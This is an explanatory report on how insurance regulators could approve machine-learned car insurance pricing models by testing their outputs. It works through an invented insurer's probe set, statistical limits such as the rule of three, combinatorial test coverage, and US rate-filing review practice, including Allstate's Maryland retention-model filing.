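# Approving Learned Decision Models by Testing Their Outputs

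## What does it mean to approve a model by testing its outputs?

In output testing, a regulator approves a computer model by running cases through it and checking that the results fall within limits the regulator set beforehand. The regulator does not examine how the model reaches those results. The method matters most for learned models, whose rules for turning inputs into outputs are fitted to data rather than written by a programmer.

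Car insurance is a natural place to try output testing. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) summarises surveys by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators work together. In the 2021 survey of 193 car insurers, 88% were using, planning or exploring artificial intelligence or machine learning, and 40% were doing so to set prices. These shares are probably higher today.

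A regulator who approves such a model on its outputs has seen only a sample of its behaviour, which may have missed the bad cases. The company may also give examiners different prices from those it gives customers, or change the model a month later.

### An invented insurer

Alder Mutual, an invented company, wants to use a learned model to price its car insurance. The model calculates an annual price from five inputs: the driver's age, the number of accidents in the past five years, the distance driven in a year, the car and the postcode. Alder expects to quote for 200,000 drivers a year.

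The regulator writes 400 driver profiles. Each is a probe, or test case, and the 400 together are the probe set. For each probe, the regulator sets an approved range within which the price must fall. One probe is a 40-year-old with no accidents who drives 8,000 miles a year in a five-year-old hatchback and lives in a mid-sized town. The regulator's actuary (a specialist in the mathematics of insurance risk) expects such a driver to cost $700 a year in claims, based on claims records from every insurer in the state. The actuary adds $350 for expenses and profit and allows $150 either way, which gives a range of $900 to $1,200.

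Here are four of the 400 results. The distance, car and postcode are the same in each.

| Probe | Approved range | Model's price | Within range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 40, no accidents | $900–$1,200 | $1,040 | Yes |
| Age 40, one accident | $950–$1,500 | $985 | Yes |
| Age 19, no accidents | $1,900–$2,600 | $2,710 | No |
| Age 72, no accidents | $850–$1,250 | $1,120 | Yes |

The 19-year-old's price is $110 too high. A strict regulator refuses the model until Alder corrects it, but a laxer one might tolerate a few failures in 400.

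The Nova Scotia Regulatory and Appeals Board already does something close to this for car insurance. Under its *Rate Filing Requirements for Automobile Insurance* (2018), an insurer seeking approval for its prices fills in a spreadsheet of standard driver profiles, giving the current and proposed price for each profile that the filing affects. It must rate each driver strictly on the facts supplied. If a profile doesn't determine a single price, the insurer reports the highest and lowest possible prices. The Board may ask for different profiles next time, but the set listed on its *Trend Selections from Board Consulting Actuaries* page took effect in April 2022, so insurers have had years to learn which profiles to expect.

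In the Canadian procedure, unlike Alder's, the insurer runs the profiles itself and reports the results. In a confidential part of the filing, the Board also receives the pricing algorithm, the base rates and the actuarial reasoning behind them, so the profiles supplement a review of the method instead of replacing it as they do at Alder.

### What the regulator can see

Alder's regulator has black-box access, which means it can only submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access would let it examine the model's code, its parameters (the numbers set by fitting the model to data) and its internal calculations. A regulator can also ask for training data, documentation, test results and logs, which the company keeps outside the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this "outside-the-box" access and counts source code as part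 of it. The paper argues that black-box access is not enough for rigorous audits, though other researchers dispute this for some kinds of audit.

There are many levels of access between black box and white box. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, treat access as a spectrum that runs from the model's answer alone, through the raw score behind the answer, to the layers of internal calculation. Access to supporting records is separate from that spectrum. A regulator could have all of Alder's training data and still see only the prices the model produces.

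For systems the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, authorities get full access to documentation and to training, validation and testing data, as far as their tasks require, according to the European Commission's *Article 74* page. They can get source code only on a reasoned request, when they need it to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Testing and checks of the data and documentation must first have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

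Black-box testing attracts regulators partly because learned models are hard to read. According to the NAIC's *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), most models behind US car and home insurance prices at the time were generalised linear models. Such a model predicts an average cost μ by the formula μ = g⁻¹(Xβ), where X holds facts about the driver, β holds weights learned from the data, and g is a fixed function. When g is a logarithm, the formula in its simplest form amounts to a table of multipliers. With a base price of $800, a factor of 1.3 for a town postcode and 1.25 for an accident, a town driver pays $1,040 without an accident and $1,300 with one. Anyone with the table can see that an accident adds 25% to every driver's price.

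The NAIC warned that even these models produce results that are difficult to explain to a consumer. Alder's model is harder to explain because it combines several hundred decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the driver, and has no single factor for accidents. The effect of an accident depends on every other input, and may be positive for one driver and negative for another.

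Trade secrets are another reason to test outputs. Companies resist deeper access because it could expose confidential business information, as Goyal and colleagues describe. A probe reveals only a price, which any customer could get by asking for a quote, although outsiders can reconstruct some features of a model from enough queries. Casper and colleagues recount that Google, lobbying on a draft of the AI Act in 2021, told the EU there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. They call the claim unsubstantiated.

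Staffing also makes output testing attractive. Many US state insurance departments have no actuary of their own. The NAIC reviews models on their behalf, but the draft of its *Model Review Manual* (2025) limits that help mostly to the 20 largest insurance groups and to outside vendors active in ten or more states, and allows each state two initial reviews a month. Checking a spreadsheet of 400 prices against acceptable ranges takes little staff time, but an actuary still has to set those ranges, such as $900 to $1,200 for a 40-year-old in a hatchback.

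### Three kinds of check

The table above shows a range check, which compares one output with fixed limits. Each probe either passes or fails, but the result is only as reliable as the limits. If the actuary has underestimated what 19-year-olds cost to insure, the model's $2,710 may be the better figure.

A regulator can often tell how two prices should compare without knowing what either should be. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, an idea that the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) credits to a researcher named Chen. The tester runs one case, alters it in a known way, runs the altered case, and checks a relation between the two outputs. For Alder the relation is that adding an accident must not lower the price:

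price(profile with one more accident) ≥ price(same profile without it)

The model charges the 40-year-old $1,040 with a clean record and $985 after an accident. Both prices are within their approved ranges, but the model fails the test because the accident lowers this driver's price by $55. The failure proves a fault even though nobody knows the correct price for either profile. Passing proves much less, because a model that charged every driver $5,000 would satisfy the relation for every pair.

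The remaining check compares average prices between groups. Say the probe set contains 100 drivers from group A and 100 from group B, and the model's prices average $1,100 for A and $1,160 for B. If the regulator allows a gap of at most $50, the model fails because its gap is $60, even if all 200 prices are within range.

Some outputs are decisions, such as whether to offer cover at all. There a common measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share receiving a favourable decision. If Alder offers cover to 88 of the 100 drivers in A and 79 of the 100 in B, the gap is 9 percentage points. In symbols,

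gap = |P(offer | A) − P(offer | B)| ≤ ε

where ε is the tolerance. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes the black-box version of this check, in which the auditor collects a set of inputs, queries the model on each, and computes the gap from the answers. Goyal and colleagues point out that no single query can reveal such a gap, because it is a difference between averages. Nor does a gap show its own cause: drivers in group B may simply cover more miles.

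### Invented drivers and real customers

Alder's 400 drivers are invented, so the regulator can change one fact about a driver and hold the rest fixed. ProPublica's journalists did this in Illinois with a single profile, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), which reanalyses their data, counts 31,382 quotes for that teacher, one from each of 34 insurers in each of 923 zip codes.

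In *Testing software for non-discrimination*, Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025) submitted many driver profiles to an Italian price-comparison website and compared the quotes for pairs that differed in one attribute. As a control, they also submitted identical queries twice. In 98% of the control pairs, the cheapest quotes were within €5 of each other. Price updates during the two weeks of data collection may explain some of the larger differences. A regulator running a fixed copy of Alder's model would not have that source of noise.

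Records of real customers provide information that invented probes lack, including the actual mix of people. Suppose Alder charges groups A and B the same in towns but charges B drivers $100 more in the country. If 40 of every 100 probes in each group are country drivers, the average gap is $40, which is within the $50 tolerance. But if 90 of every 100 actual customers in each group live in the country, the average gap among customers is $90, which is over the tolerance.

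A customer's record also includes any claims the driver later made. Invented drivers have no claims, so their profiles cannot be used to check whether prices match costs. However, Alder's customer records leave out people who saw a high quote and went elsewhere.

### What an approval could mean

Suppose Alder corrects its model and all 400 probes pass. The regulator might conclude that every price the model can produce is acceptable, that nearly all are, or that the average price for each group is. US regulators require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, but that standard does not by itself settle which of these conclusions they need to show.

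One bad price refutes the claim about every output, but good prices establish it only if they cover all the cases or the regulator knows something about the model's structure. If Alder's model accepts 68 ages, 5 accident counts, 10 distance bands, 1,000 cars and 500 postcodes, it can price 1.7 billion different drivers, and 400 probes cover about one in four million of them. A regulator with its own copy of the model could check the accident relation across the whole list in about two days, at 10,000 prices a second. With three more inputs of ten values each, the check would take more than five years.

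Even a thorough grid of queries leaves some inputs untested. Rondina and colleagues made 7,680 queries, one for each combination of the values they chose for ten attributes, but they chose only two ages, 25 and 32. Knowing a model's structure can help cover the untested inputs. If the model is a simple table of multipliers, an accident factor above 1 shows that an accident raises the model's output for every driver. Casper and colleagues write that without further assumptions of this sort, a finite number of queries in general guarantees nothing about a black box.

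A claim that "nearly all" of a model's prices are acceptable must specify the population it covers. Most of the 1.7 billion possible driver profiles match no real driver, and a model could misprice 1% of possible profiles but 30% of customers if customers cluster where it goes wrong. To support a claim about the 200,000 people Alder will quote for, the regulator needs a random sample of such people. Four hundred profiles that an expert picked by hand may be better for finding faults, but the regulator can't use them to estimate how common faults are. The claim also allows considerable harm, since 2,000 drivers a year would get an unacceptable price even if 99% of Alder's prices were acceptable.

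To check a group average, the regulator needs enough outputs from each group, in the proportions in which real customers occur. Individual prices need not be correct, since an overcharge of $300 cancels an undercharge of $300. The Italian results show that large individual differences can produce a small average. Rondina and colleagues compared women with otherwise identical men, using the mean of the five cheapest quotes. The median difference was zero and the average was €4, but the woman's price was at least €128 higher in one pair in twenty and at least €61 lower in another one in twenty. Acceptable individual prices also don't guarantee an acceptable average. Alder's range for the 40-year-old is $300 wide, so the model could charge every such driver in group A $900 and every one in group B $1,200 and still pass every range check.

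## How much can a limited number of test cases prove?

Suppose for now that Alder is honest and doesn't change its model, so every customer gets the price the regulator would get by submitting that customer's details. How much a sample of prices proves then depends on how the regulator chose the sample and what else the regulator knows about the model.

### The rule of three

Say the model would give an unacceptable price to a fraction p of Alder's customers. The regulator draws n customers at random and submits their details as probes. Each probe passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The regulator then looks for the value of p at which a clean result would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

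(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If all n random probes pass, the regulator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 for a large series, or 12 in 100 for a small one. The approximation works even for small samples. With 20 patients, it gives an upper limit of 15%, while the exact figure is 14%.

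If Alder's 400 probes had been a random sample, 400 passes would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.75%, or 1,500 of its 200,000 drivers. With 3,000 passes, the limit falls to 0.1%, which is 200 drivers at Alder or 2,000 people at an insurer with two million customers. One failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%. The number of inputs doesn't appear in the formula, so 3,000 random probes prove as much about a model with 500 inputs as about one with five.

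If Alder corrects a fault that the probes exposed, the regulator needs a fresh random sample. The old probes will probably pass because Alder's programmers knew which prices to fix.

The 95% describes the test, not the probability that a particular model is sound. A model that misprices 0.1% of customers passes 3,000 random probes about 5% of the time. If nine in ten of the models that insurers submit are like this and the rest misprice nobody, 31% of the models that pass are faulty. If only half of the submitted models are faulty, about 5% of those that pass are faulty. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends including such background knowledge in the calculation, and warns that cautious upper limits can mislead people who use them in later decisions. For example, a regulator who treated the limit as an estimate would rate an insurer tested on 300 probes as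 ten times worse than one tested on 3,000, even if both passed every probe.

The limit also holds only for the population from which the regulator drew the probes. Suppose that the model misprices one in ten drivers under 21 and nobody else, and that under-21s are 0.5% of Alder's customers. The overall failure rate is 0.05%, so the model has a 22% chance of passing 3,000 random probes. The next year Alder advertises at universities, and under-21s become 5% of its customers. The failure rate is now 0.5%, five times the regulator's limit, although nobody has changed the model.

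### Small groups

A random sample of 3,000 probes includes about three from a group that makes up 0.1% of customers, and one time in twenty it includes none. At Alder such a group is 200 people, perhaps everyone who asks for a quote from one rural postcode. If the sample includes three of them and all three pass, the exact upper limit on the group's mispricing rate is 63%. The model could misprice 126 of the 200 and still have a one-in-twenty chance of passing all three tests.

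Drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that nobody saw in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. For a subgroup, n is the number of patients in it, so a large trial may provide little evidence about the oldest patients.

The regulator can address this by sampling each group separately. For the rural postcode, it could price all 200 drivers. For larger groups, 300 passes from each would bring each group's limit to 1%. But if a model misprices 1% of drivers in each of 50 groups, two or three of the groups will pass by luck. To be 95% confident in all 50 limits at once, the regulator needs about 690 probes per group, or 34,500 altogether. Combining characteristics, such as age and postcode, increases the number of groups.

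### Covering combinations of inputs

Many pricing models use more inputs than Alder's five. With 20 rating variables of five levels each, there are 5²⁰ possible profiles, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. At 10,000 prices a second, pricing them all would take 300 years.

Software testers face the same problem. Rick Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describe a partial solution in *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (2010). They found that most software failures depend on only one or two inputs, and that none of the failures they studied depended on more than six. In one NASA program, 67% of the failures required only one specific input value, 93% required at most two, and 98% required at most three.

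If a fault appears whenever two particular values occur together, a tester can find it without trying every profile. The tests only need to include every pair of values together in at least one test, which testers call pairwise coverage. Each test covers many pairs, since a profile with 20 inputs contains 190 of them. Testers can cover triples or larger combinations in the same way. NIST gives the example of a word processor with ten on/off settings, which allow 1,024 combinations, where 13 tests cover every combination of any three settings.

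The number of tests needed to cover every combination of values of any t inputs grows in proportion to vᵗ log n, where n is the number of inputs and v is the number of values each can take. Adding inputs therefore adds few tests, but covering larger combinations adds many. For 20 inputs with six values each, NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists a set of 6,015 tests that covers every combination of values of any four inputs. Inputs with five values each would need no more tests than that.

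A test set that covers every four-way combination of values is certain to trigger any fault that always appears when four or fewer particular values coincide, but it may miss a fault that needs five. NIST estimates that pairwise sets may miss 10% to 40% of faults or more. Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* page describes testing all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", but also states that this doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

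Testers must also reduce inputs such as age and distance to a few values, so they miss faults that occur only between those values. If they test ages 18, 30, 45, 60 and 75, they won't discover that the model doubles the price at 25.

Each test also needs an expected result. If an actuary takes five minutes to set an approved range for each one, 6,015 tests take about 500 hours. A computer can check relations such as "an accident must not lower the price" without these ranges.

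It is less clear how well the method works for learned models. Kuhn's evidence comes from conventional software, where a fault is often a wrong line of code that runs whenever certain conditions hold. Alder's decision trees might overcharge some van drivers over 70 but not others, because other inputs also affect the price. A single test of such a driver could easily miss the fault. Larger test sets reduce this risk. In the 6,015-test set, each pair of values occurs about 167 times on average, so even a fault that affects 5% of these drivers would probably show up.

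Learned models also depend on how often each combination occurred in their training data, as Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*. Simple coverage doesn't measure that frequency. In their experiments, uneven data sometimes improved performance and sometimes worsened it, and adding more data didn't always remove the effect. A regulator with Alder's training data could therefore look for rare combinations to test, but couldn't assume that the model prices them badly.

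Testers can also measure the coverage of tests they already have. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* reports that 7,489 tests for a NASA spacecraft missed about 6% of pairs. An open-source test set for TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, missed more than half of the pairs and almost all of the triples. The same calculation would show which pairs are missing from the 400 profiles that Alder's regulator wrote.

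Software that generates these test sets can invent impossible drivers, such as an 18-year-old with 30 years' driving experience. No customer will ever fit that profile, and the model has no data from which to learn its price, so a failure there may matter little. However, deleting the profile could also remove the only test of some realistic pair of values. NIST recommends specifying impossible combinations in the software so that it builds a set without them. Rare combinations should stay in, because a 19-year-old who drives 40,000 miles a year is unusual but may well ask for a quote.

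Random probes help estimate how often a model fails, and targeted probes help find rare faults. Suppose the model overcharges every driver over 80 who owns a sports car, and one customer in 50,000 fits this description. A random sample of 3,000 has a 6% chance of including such a driver, while a pairwise set that includes both values is certain to. But the pairwise set can't show whether the fault affects four customers a year or 4,000. The regulator also can't add the two kinds of probe together, so 3,000 random passes and 3,000 targeted ones still give an upper limit of 3/3,000 on the failure rate, not 3/6,000.

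### What assumptions buy

To prove that every price is acceptable without testing them all, the regulator needs an assumption about the model's structure. One is that the price never changes too abruptly. Scale every input to run from 0 to 1, and measure the distance between two drivers by the input on which they differ most. Suppose the regulator knows that the price changes by at most L dollars per unit of distance:

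|price(x) − price(y)| ≤ L × distance(x, y)

The regulator can learn every price to within ε dollars by dividing each input's scale into intervals of width 2ε/L and placing probes at the midpoints. Every possible driver is then within ε/L of a probe, so the driver's price is within ε of the probe's price. This takes about L/2ε probes for one input and (L/2ε)ᵈ for d inputs.

If L is $2,000 and ε is $100, the regulator needs ten points per input. At 10,000 prices a second, the work grows like this:

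| Inputs (d) | Probes needed | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.01 seconds |
| 5 | 100,000 | 10 seconds |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 12 days |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 317 million years |

Choosing the probes more cleverly doesn't help much. *Topics in Convex Optimisation* (Fawzi, 2019) proves that even finding the lowest price to within ε can take roughly (L/3ε)ᵈ probes. With fewer, at least one small block of profiles contains no probe. The price could dip by 1.5ε inside that block without breaking the smoothness limit, and every probe would return the same price as it would without the dip. In the example above, the dip would be an undetected $150 undercharge. With 20 inputs, ruling it out would take more than 10¹⁵ probes.

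The regulator also needs a trustworthy value for L. If two similar drivers get very different prices, L must be large, but no finite number of probes can prove that it is small. Smoothness also doesn't help with postcodes or car models, which have no natural distance between them.

Guaranteed monotonicity, meaning that raising an input never lowers the price, can be much more useful. Suppose the model charges a 40-year-old $960 for driving 5,000 miles a year and $1,150 for 15,000. If the price can't fall as distance rises, the price for any distance in between must be between $960 and $1,150.

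This works for any number of inputs at once, provided the price can only rise with each of them. The regulator could test a driver with no accidents, a short annual distance and a cheap car, then one with two accidents, a long annual distance and an expensive car. The price for every driver in between must lie between those two prices. But that range may be wide, and the method doesn't suit every input. Young and very old drivers both tend to cost more to insure than middle-aged ones, so the price doesn't move in one direction with age, and postcodes have no order.

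Guaranteeing a model's average output can take a very large number of tests, even if the model is monotone. *The Curse of Dimensionality for Monotone and Convex Functions of Many Variables* (Hinrichs, Novak and Woźniakowski, 2010) proves that, for monotone functions with d inputs and outputs between 0 and 1, any method without random choices needs at least 2ᵈ(1 − 2ε) points to guarantee the average to within ε. The proof constructs two monotone functions that agree at every point tested but have very different averages. For 20 inputs and an error of 0.1, the minimum is about 840,000 points. If a typical error of 0.1 is acceptable instead of a guaranteed limit, 1/ε² random points are enough, which is 100 for any number of inputs.

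Ordinary learned models needn't satisfy either assumption. A decision tree might price drivers differently if they cover more than 12,000 miles a year, so the price can jump between 12,000 and 12,001. A neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, usually produces prices that change without jumps, but they may change very steeply. Either kind of model can also learn to lower the price for an accident, as Alder's model did for the 40-year-old.

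Developers can build monotonicity into a neural network. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) describes one way to do this for a medical model, which is to square the network's weights so that none is negative. If each layer's output also rises with its input, raising an input can never lower the result.

Training a network to avoid violations gives a weaker guarantee. In the experiments of *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026), only one such method prevented all monotonicity violations in every run, and the networks in those tests had just one input. In tests of convexity, another restriction on a function's shape, the trained networks satisfied the constraint less well as the number of inputs grew. A network built to be convex always satisfied it but was less accurate.

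Limiting how inputs interact can help even more. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) presents a neural network that adds up separate effects for single inputs and pairs of inputs. The network predicted better than the other methods in most of the paper's comparisons.

Suppose the regulator knows that a model's price is a sum of terms that each depend on at most two inputs, and that there are 20 inputs with five levels each. It gets the model's prices for one baseline driver, the 80 drivers who differ from the baseline in one input, and the 3,040 who differ in two. Those 3,121 prices determine the prices of all 9.5 × 10¹³ profiles. But these tests can't prove that the model has no interactions among three or more inputs, so the regulator has to learn that from the model's design.

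### Very low failure rates

Some systems must fail so rarely that testing can't show whether they are good enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes this argument about systems such as aircraft controls. It considers a requirement that the chance of failure on a ten-hour mission be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. The first failure would take, on average, over a million years to appear with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

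Engineers had hoped to avoid the wait by running three separately written programs and taking a majority vote. If each program fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, at least two will fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. A regulator who used a second pricing model to supply the expected prices could have the same problem, since two models fitted to the same claims records may make the same mistakes.

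The argument is weaker for pricing, because Alder's model can run a year's worth of quotes in 20 seconds. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can establish very low failure rates for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but run quickly in tests. They calculate that, at a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time is over a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but 16 days for one that receives an input a month. To show that the model misprices fewer than one driver in 200,000, or about one a year at Alder, the regulator would need 600,000 random probes, which the model could price in a minute.

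Judging the answers is harder, as Butler and Finelli also point out. Setting 600,000 approved ranges at five minutes each would take an actuary 50,000 hours. A formula could generate the ranges instantly, but any mistakes in the formula would become mistakes in the test. For checks that a computer can make alone, the regulator could test the model on the records of all 200,000 of last year's drivers instead of a sample, which would leave uncertainty only about next year's drivers.

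Other researchers also see a role for testing at less extreme levels of reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though measuring it is probably not practical in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that only relatively modest claims about reliability can be justified scientifically.

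Tests that support only modest claims may be enough for pricing, because an insurer can refund an overcharge. If 200 of Alder's drivers each pay $110 too much, the refunds total $22,000, and Alder also has to find those drivers. A regulator could reasonably accept that risk if Alder keeps checking its prices and refunds any overcharges.

However, refunds only help when someone notices the error, and a driver who sees a single price can't tell that it is $110 too high. A refund also can't help someone who saw an inflated quote, went without insurance and then had an accident. Enough undercharges could leave Alder unable to pay claims. Because the model treats similar drivers alike, its errors may fall repeatedly on the same people. The 200 overcharged drivers might all live in one postcode that the random sample missed, and the model would overcharge them again at every renewal.

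## How do US insurance regulators review pricing models?

Each US state regulates its own car insurance prices. State regulators judge pricing models mostly by reading the documents insurers send them. They seldom run test cases through a model themselves, although Florida's reviewers of hurricane models examine outputs in detail.

### The legal standard

State laws generally require that insurance rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. The definitions vary, but the NAIC has written a model rating law that states can copy or adapt. Broadly, a rate is excessive if it is likely to bring the insurer an unreasonably high profit, and inadequate if it is too low to cover expected claims and expenses. It is unfairly discriminatory if differences in price don't fairly reflect differences in expected costs.

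Whether rates are excessive or inadequate depends mainly on the insurer's total income. Suppose Alder sells 100,000 policies at an average of $1,100, and expects each to cost $700 in claims and $300 in expenses. That leaves $100 a policy, or $10 million in total. The regulator can't work out that total from 400 sample prices without knowing how many customers pay each price and how much they are likely to claim.

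The regulator looks for unfair discrimination by comparing customers with each other. If a 19-year-old costs twice as much to insure as a 40-year-old, Alder can charge about twice as much. But if two drivers each cost $700 a year in claims, and Alder charges one of them $200 more because that driver rarely shops around, the extra $200 has nothing to do with cost. States also forbid any use of some characteristics, such as race, and a few have separate rules on testing for discrimination.

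States differ in when the review happens. In a prior-approval state, an insurer can't use new rates until the regulator approves them or a deadline passes without a decision. In a file-and-use state, the insurer submits its rates and can then charge them immediately or from a stated date. The regulator can object later, so customers may be paying prices that no regulator has examined yet.

### What the insurer files

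To use its model in a prior-approval state, Alder would submit a rate filing (the documents supporting its prices) through SERFF, an electronic system that every state uses.

In its white paper on predictive models, the NAIC advises regulators to check the overall change in prices and whether each model input relates to expected claims or expenses. It also advises them to examine the data, the assumptions and any other models that supply inputs. If Alder buys a neighbourhood risk score from another company, for example, the regulator should find out how that company calculates the score.

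Alder also has to justify its final prices, which may differ from the model's. Suppose a linear model produces a 32% increase after an accident, but Alder charges only 25% more to avoid losing customers. The NAIC notes that insurers often make such adjustments, so it recommends that a filing include evidence for the whole rating plan (the full set of rules that produce a price), not just for the statistical model.

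Some of this evidence comes from testing outputs. Alder could set aside the records of 20,000 drivers before fitting its model, then use the model to predict their claims. It could sort the drivers into ten equal groups by predicted cost and compare each group's predicted claims with its actual claims. If the cheapest group averages $310 in predicted claims and $420 in actual claims, the model underestimates what these drivers cost. Alder couldn't find this error by testing the model on invented drivers, because they have no actual claims. However, Alder chooses the records and runs the test itself.

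The insurer can also show how a new model would change its existing customers' premiums. The NAIC calls this premium disruption, and its white paper includes a sample form for reporting it. Alder might report that 3,000 of its 100,000 customers would pay at least 25% more. The regulator could then ask about the largest increases, such as a 60% rise for a 62-year-old with no accidents. This method tests the model's outputs on the insurer's real mix of customers.

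Some states also require sample premium calculations, in which the insurer works out the price for a particular driver step by step. These help the regulator check that the rating rules are complete and that the arithmetic works. They are similar to probes, but the insurer usually supplies only a few, so the regulator learns little from them about other drivers' prices.

The regulator sends the insurer its questions and compliance concerns, which are called objections. In Alder's case, the regulator might object that the rise for the 62-year-old is based on a postcode with very few claims. Alder could supply more data, combine the postcode with neighbouring ones or drop the factor. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the regulator can object again or refuse the filing, and Alder can withdraw it.

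### Reading different kinds of model

Generalised linear models are the easiest to review because the regulator can ask why each factor should affect claims and check the statistics behind it.

Those statistics matter because a factor can look precise even when it is based on very little data. Suppose 5% of Alder's customers make a claim each year, but five of the 50 who own a certain van do. A linear model could set the van's claim rate at twice the average. But even if van owners were no riskier than other customers, there would be about a 10% chance of at least five claims. The NAIC warns that these models effectively treat the data as fully credible, however little there is. It suggests looking at standard errors and confidence intervals, which show how uncertain each estimate is. A probe would return the van owner's price but not the uncertainty in the estimate behind it.

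Generalised additive models replace some fixed factors with curves. In the simplest form,

g(μ) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k)

where μ is the expected cost, β₀ is a constant and each f is a curve for one input. The regulator can look at the curve for age and see costs fall through a driver's twenties and rise again in old age. It can also ask whether a sudden bump at 47 reflects a real risk or a few unusual claims. The effects simply add up, and the inverse of g converts their sum into a cost. A regulator who has all the curves, the constant and g can therefore reproduce any of the model's outputs.

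Alder's decision trees have no such table or set of curves, so reviewers rely on summaries, such as a ranking of the inputs that most affect predictions, or a partial dependence plot. To make the plot for accidents, Alder would take a group of drivers, set each driver's accident count to zero and average the model's prices. It would then set each count to one and average the prices again.

This summary is an output test and can hide faults. If an accident raises the price by $200 for 90 of 100 drivers and lowers it by $50 for the other ten, the plot shows an average rise of $175. The regulator would see nothing wrong, although ten drivers pay less after an accident. To find them, the regulator needs the change in price for each driver.

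The NAIC has added appendices to its white paper for models other than generalised linear models (GLMs). But the June 2025 version of its *Model Review Manual* has a checklist of required information only for GLMs, with checklists for other types still to come.

### Who does the reviewing

A state that lacks the expertise to review a model can ask the NAIC for help. The state's regulator first collects the insurer's supporting documents and checks a shared database to see whether another state has already had the model reviewed. According to the NAIC, its staff reply within two business days with a date by which they can complete the review. They reserve at least four reviews a month for states that must answer filings quickly, often within 30 days.

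The NAIC's staff then write a technical report. They also reserve time for two further reviews of the insurer's answers to objections, and aim to finish each review within 30 days of receiving the answers. If important questions remain, the state arranges a call with the insurer.

The state makes every legal decision. The NAIC specifies that its staff don't write the objections sent to the insurer or recommend accepting or rejecting a model or any input. They also don't run separate analyses for disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral rule burdens one group more than others. Even after a favourable technical report, the state must therefore decide whether the prices are lawful and do any disparate impact testing itself.

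The June 2025 version of the manual may not be final. Its text refers to an initial adoption that year, but the month and day are blank.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well these reviews work, because the NAIC's reports are confidential and only regulators can use the database. Researchers therefore can't count the faults reviewers find, or compare them with the faults that test profiles would have revealed.

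### Allstate in Maryland

One filing became a public test of document review. In 2013 Allstate told Maryland's regulator that, according to a new risk analysis, nearly all of its roughly 93,000 car insurance customers in the state were paying outdated prices. Allstate proposed a formula that would move each customer's premium only part of the way to the new price. It described part of the method as a customer retention model.

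*Suckers List* (The Markup and Consumer Reports, 2020) analysed the filing and found that, among customers due an increase, those who already paid the most could have faced rises of up to 20%, while the others would have paid at most 5% more. Customers due a decrease would have received a cut of about half a percent at most.

Here is how limits like these would affect three of Alder's customers:

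| Customer | Current premium | Price based on cost | Premium under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $900 | $1,200 | $945 |
| B | $3,600 | $4,500 | $4,320 |
| C | $1,500 | $1,000 | $1,493 |

Customer C pays $493 more than the cost-based price only because C was already paying too much. Each of the three premiums lies between the old price and the new one, so none looks strange by itself.

Maryland's regulator rejected Allstate's plan as discriminatory, but regulators in other states, who had similar documents, let the company use some version of the method.

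A set of sample prices like the 400 for Alder might have missed the method completely, because the sample profiles describe a driver and a car but not the driver's current premium. They show what new customers would pay, but the unfair prices went to existing customers. Once a regulator knows that current premiums affect the price, it can easily test for this by submitting the same driver twice, with a current premium of $1,000 and then $1,500, and checking whether the prices differ.

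The journalists also needed outputs to discover the pattern. They learned from the documents that the formula existed and which information it used, but they found out who would lose by statistically analysing the premiums that Allstate's filing listed for individual customers. Allstate's case is therefore a good argument against testing a short list of standard profiles, though it also shows how much regulators can learn from outputs when they have them for every customer.

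### Re-rating real policies

After approval, state regulators check whether the company charges the prices it filed. They do this in market conduct examinations, which are inspections of how an insurer treats its customers. Examiners take a sample of policies, recalculate each premium from the filed rates, and compare it with what the customer paid.

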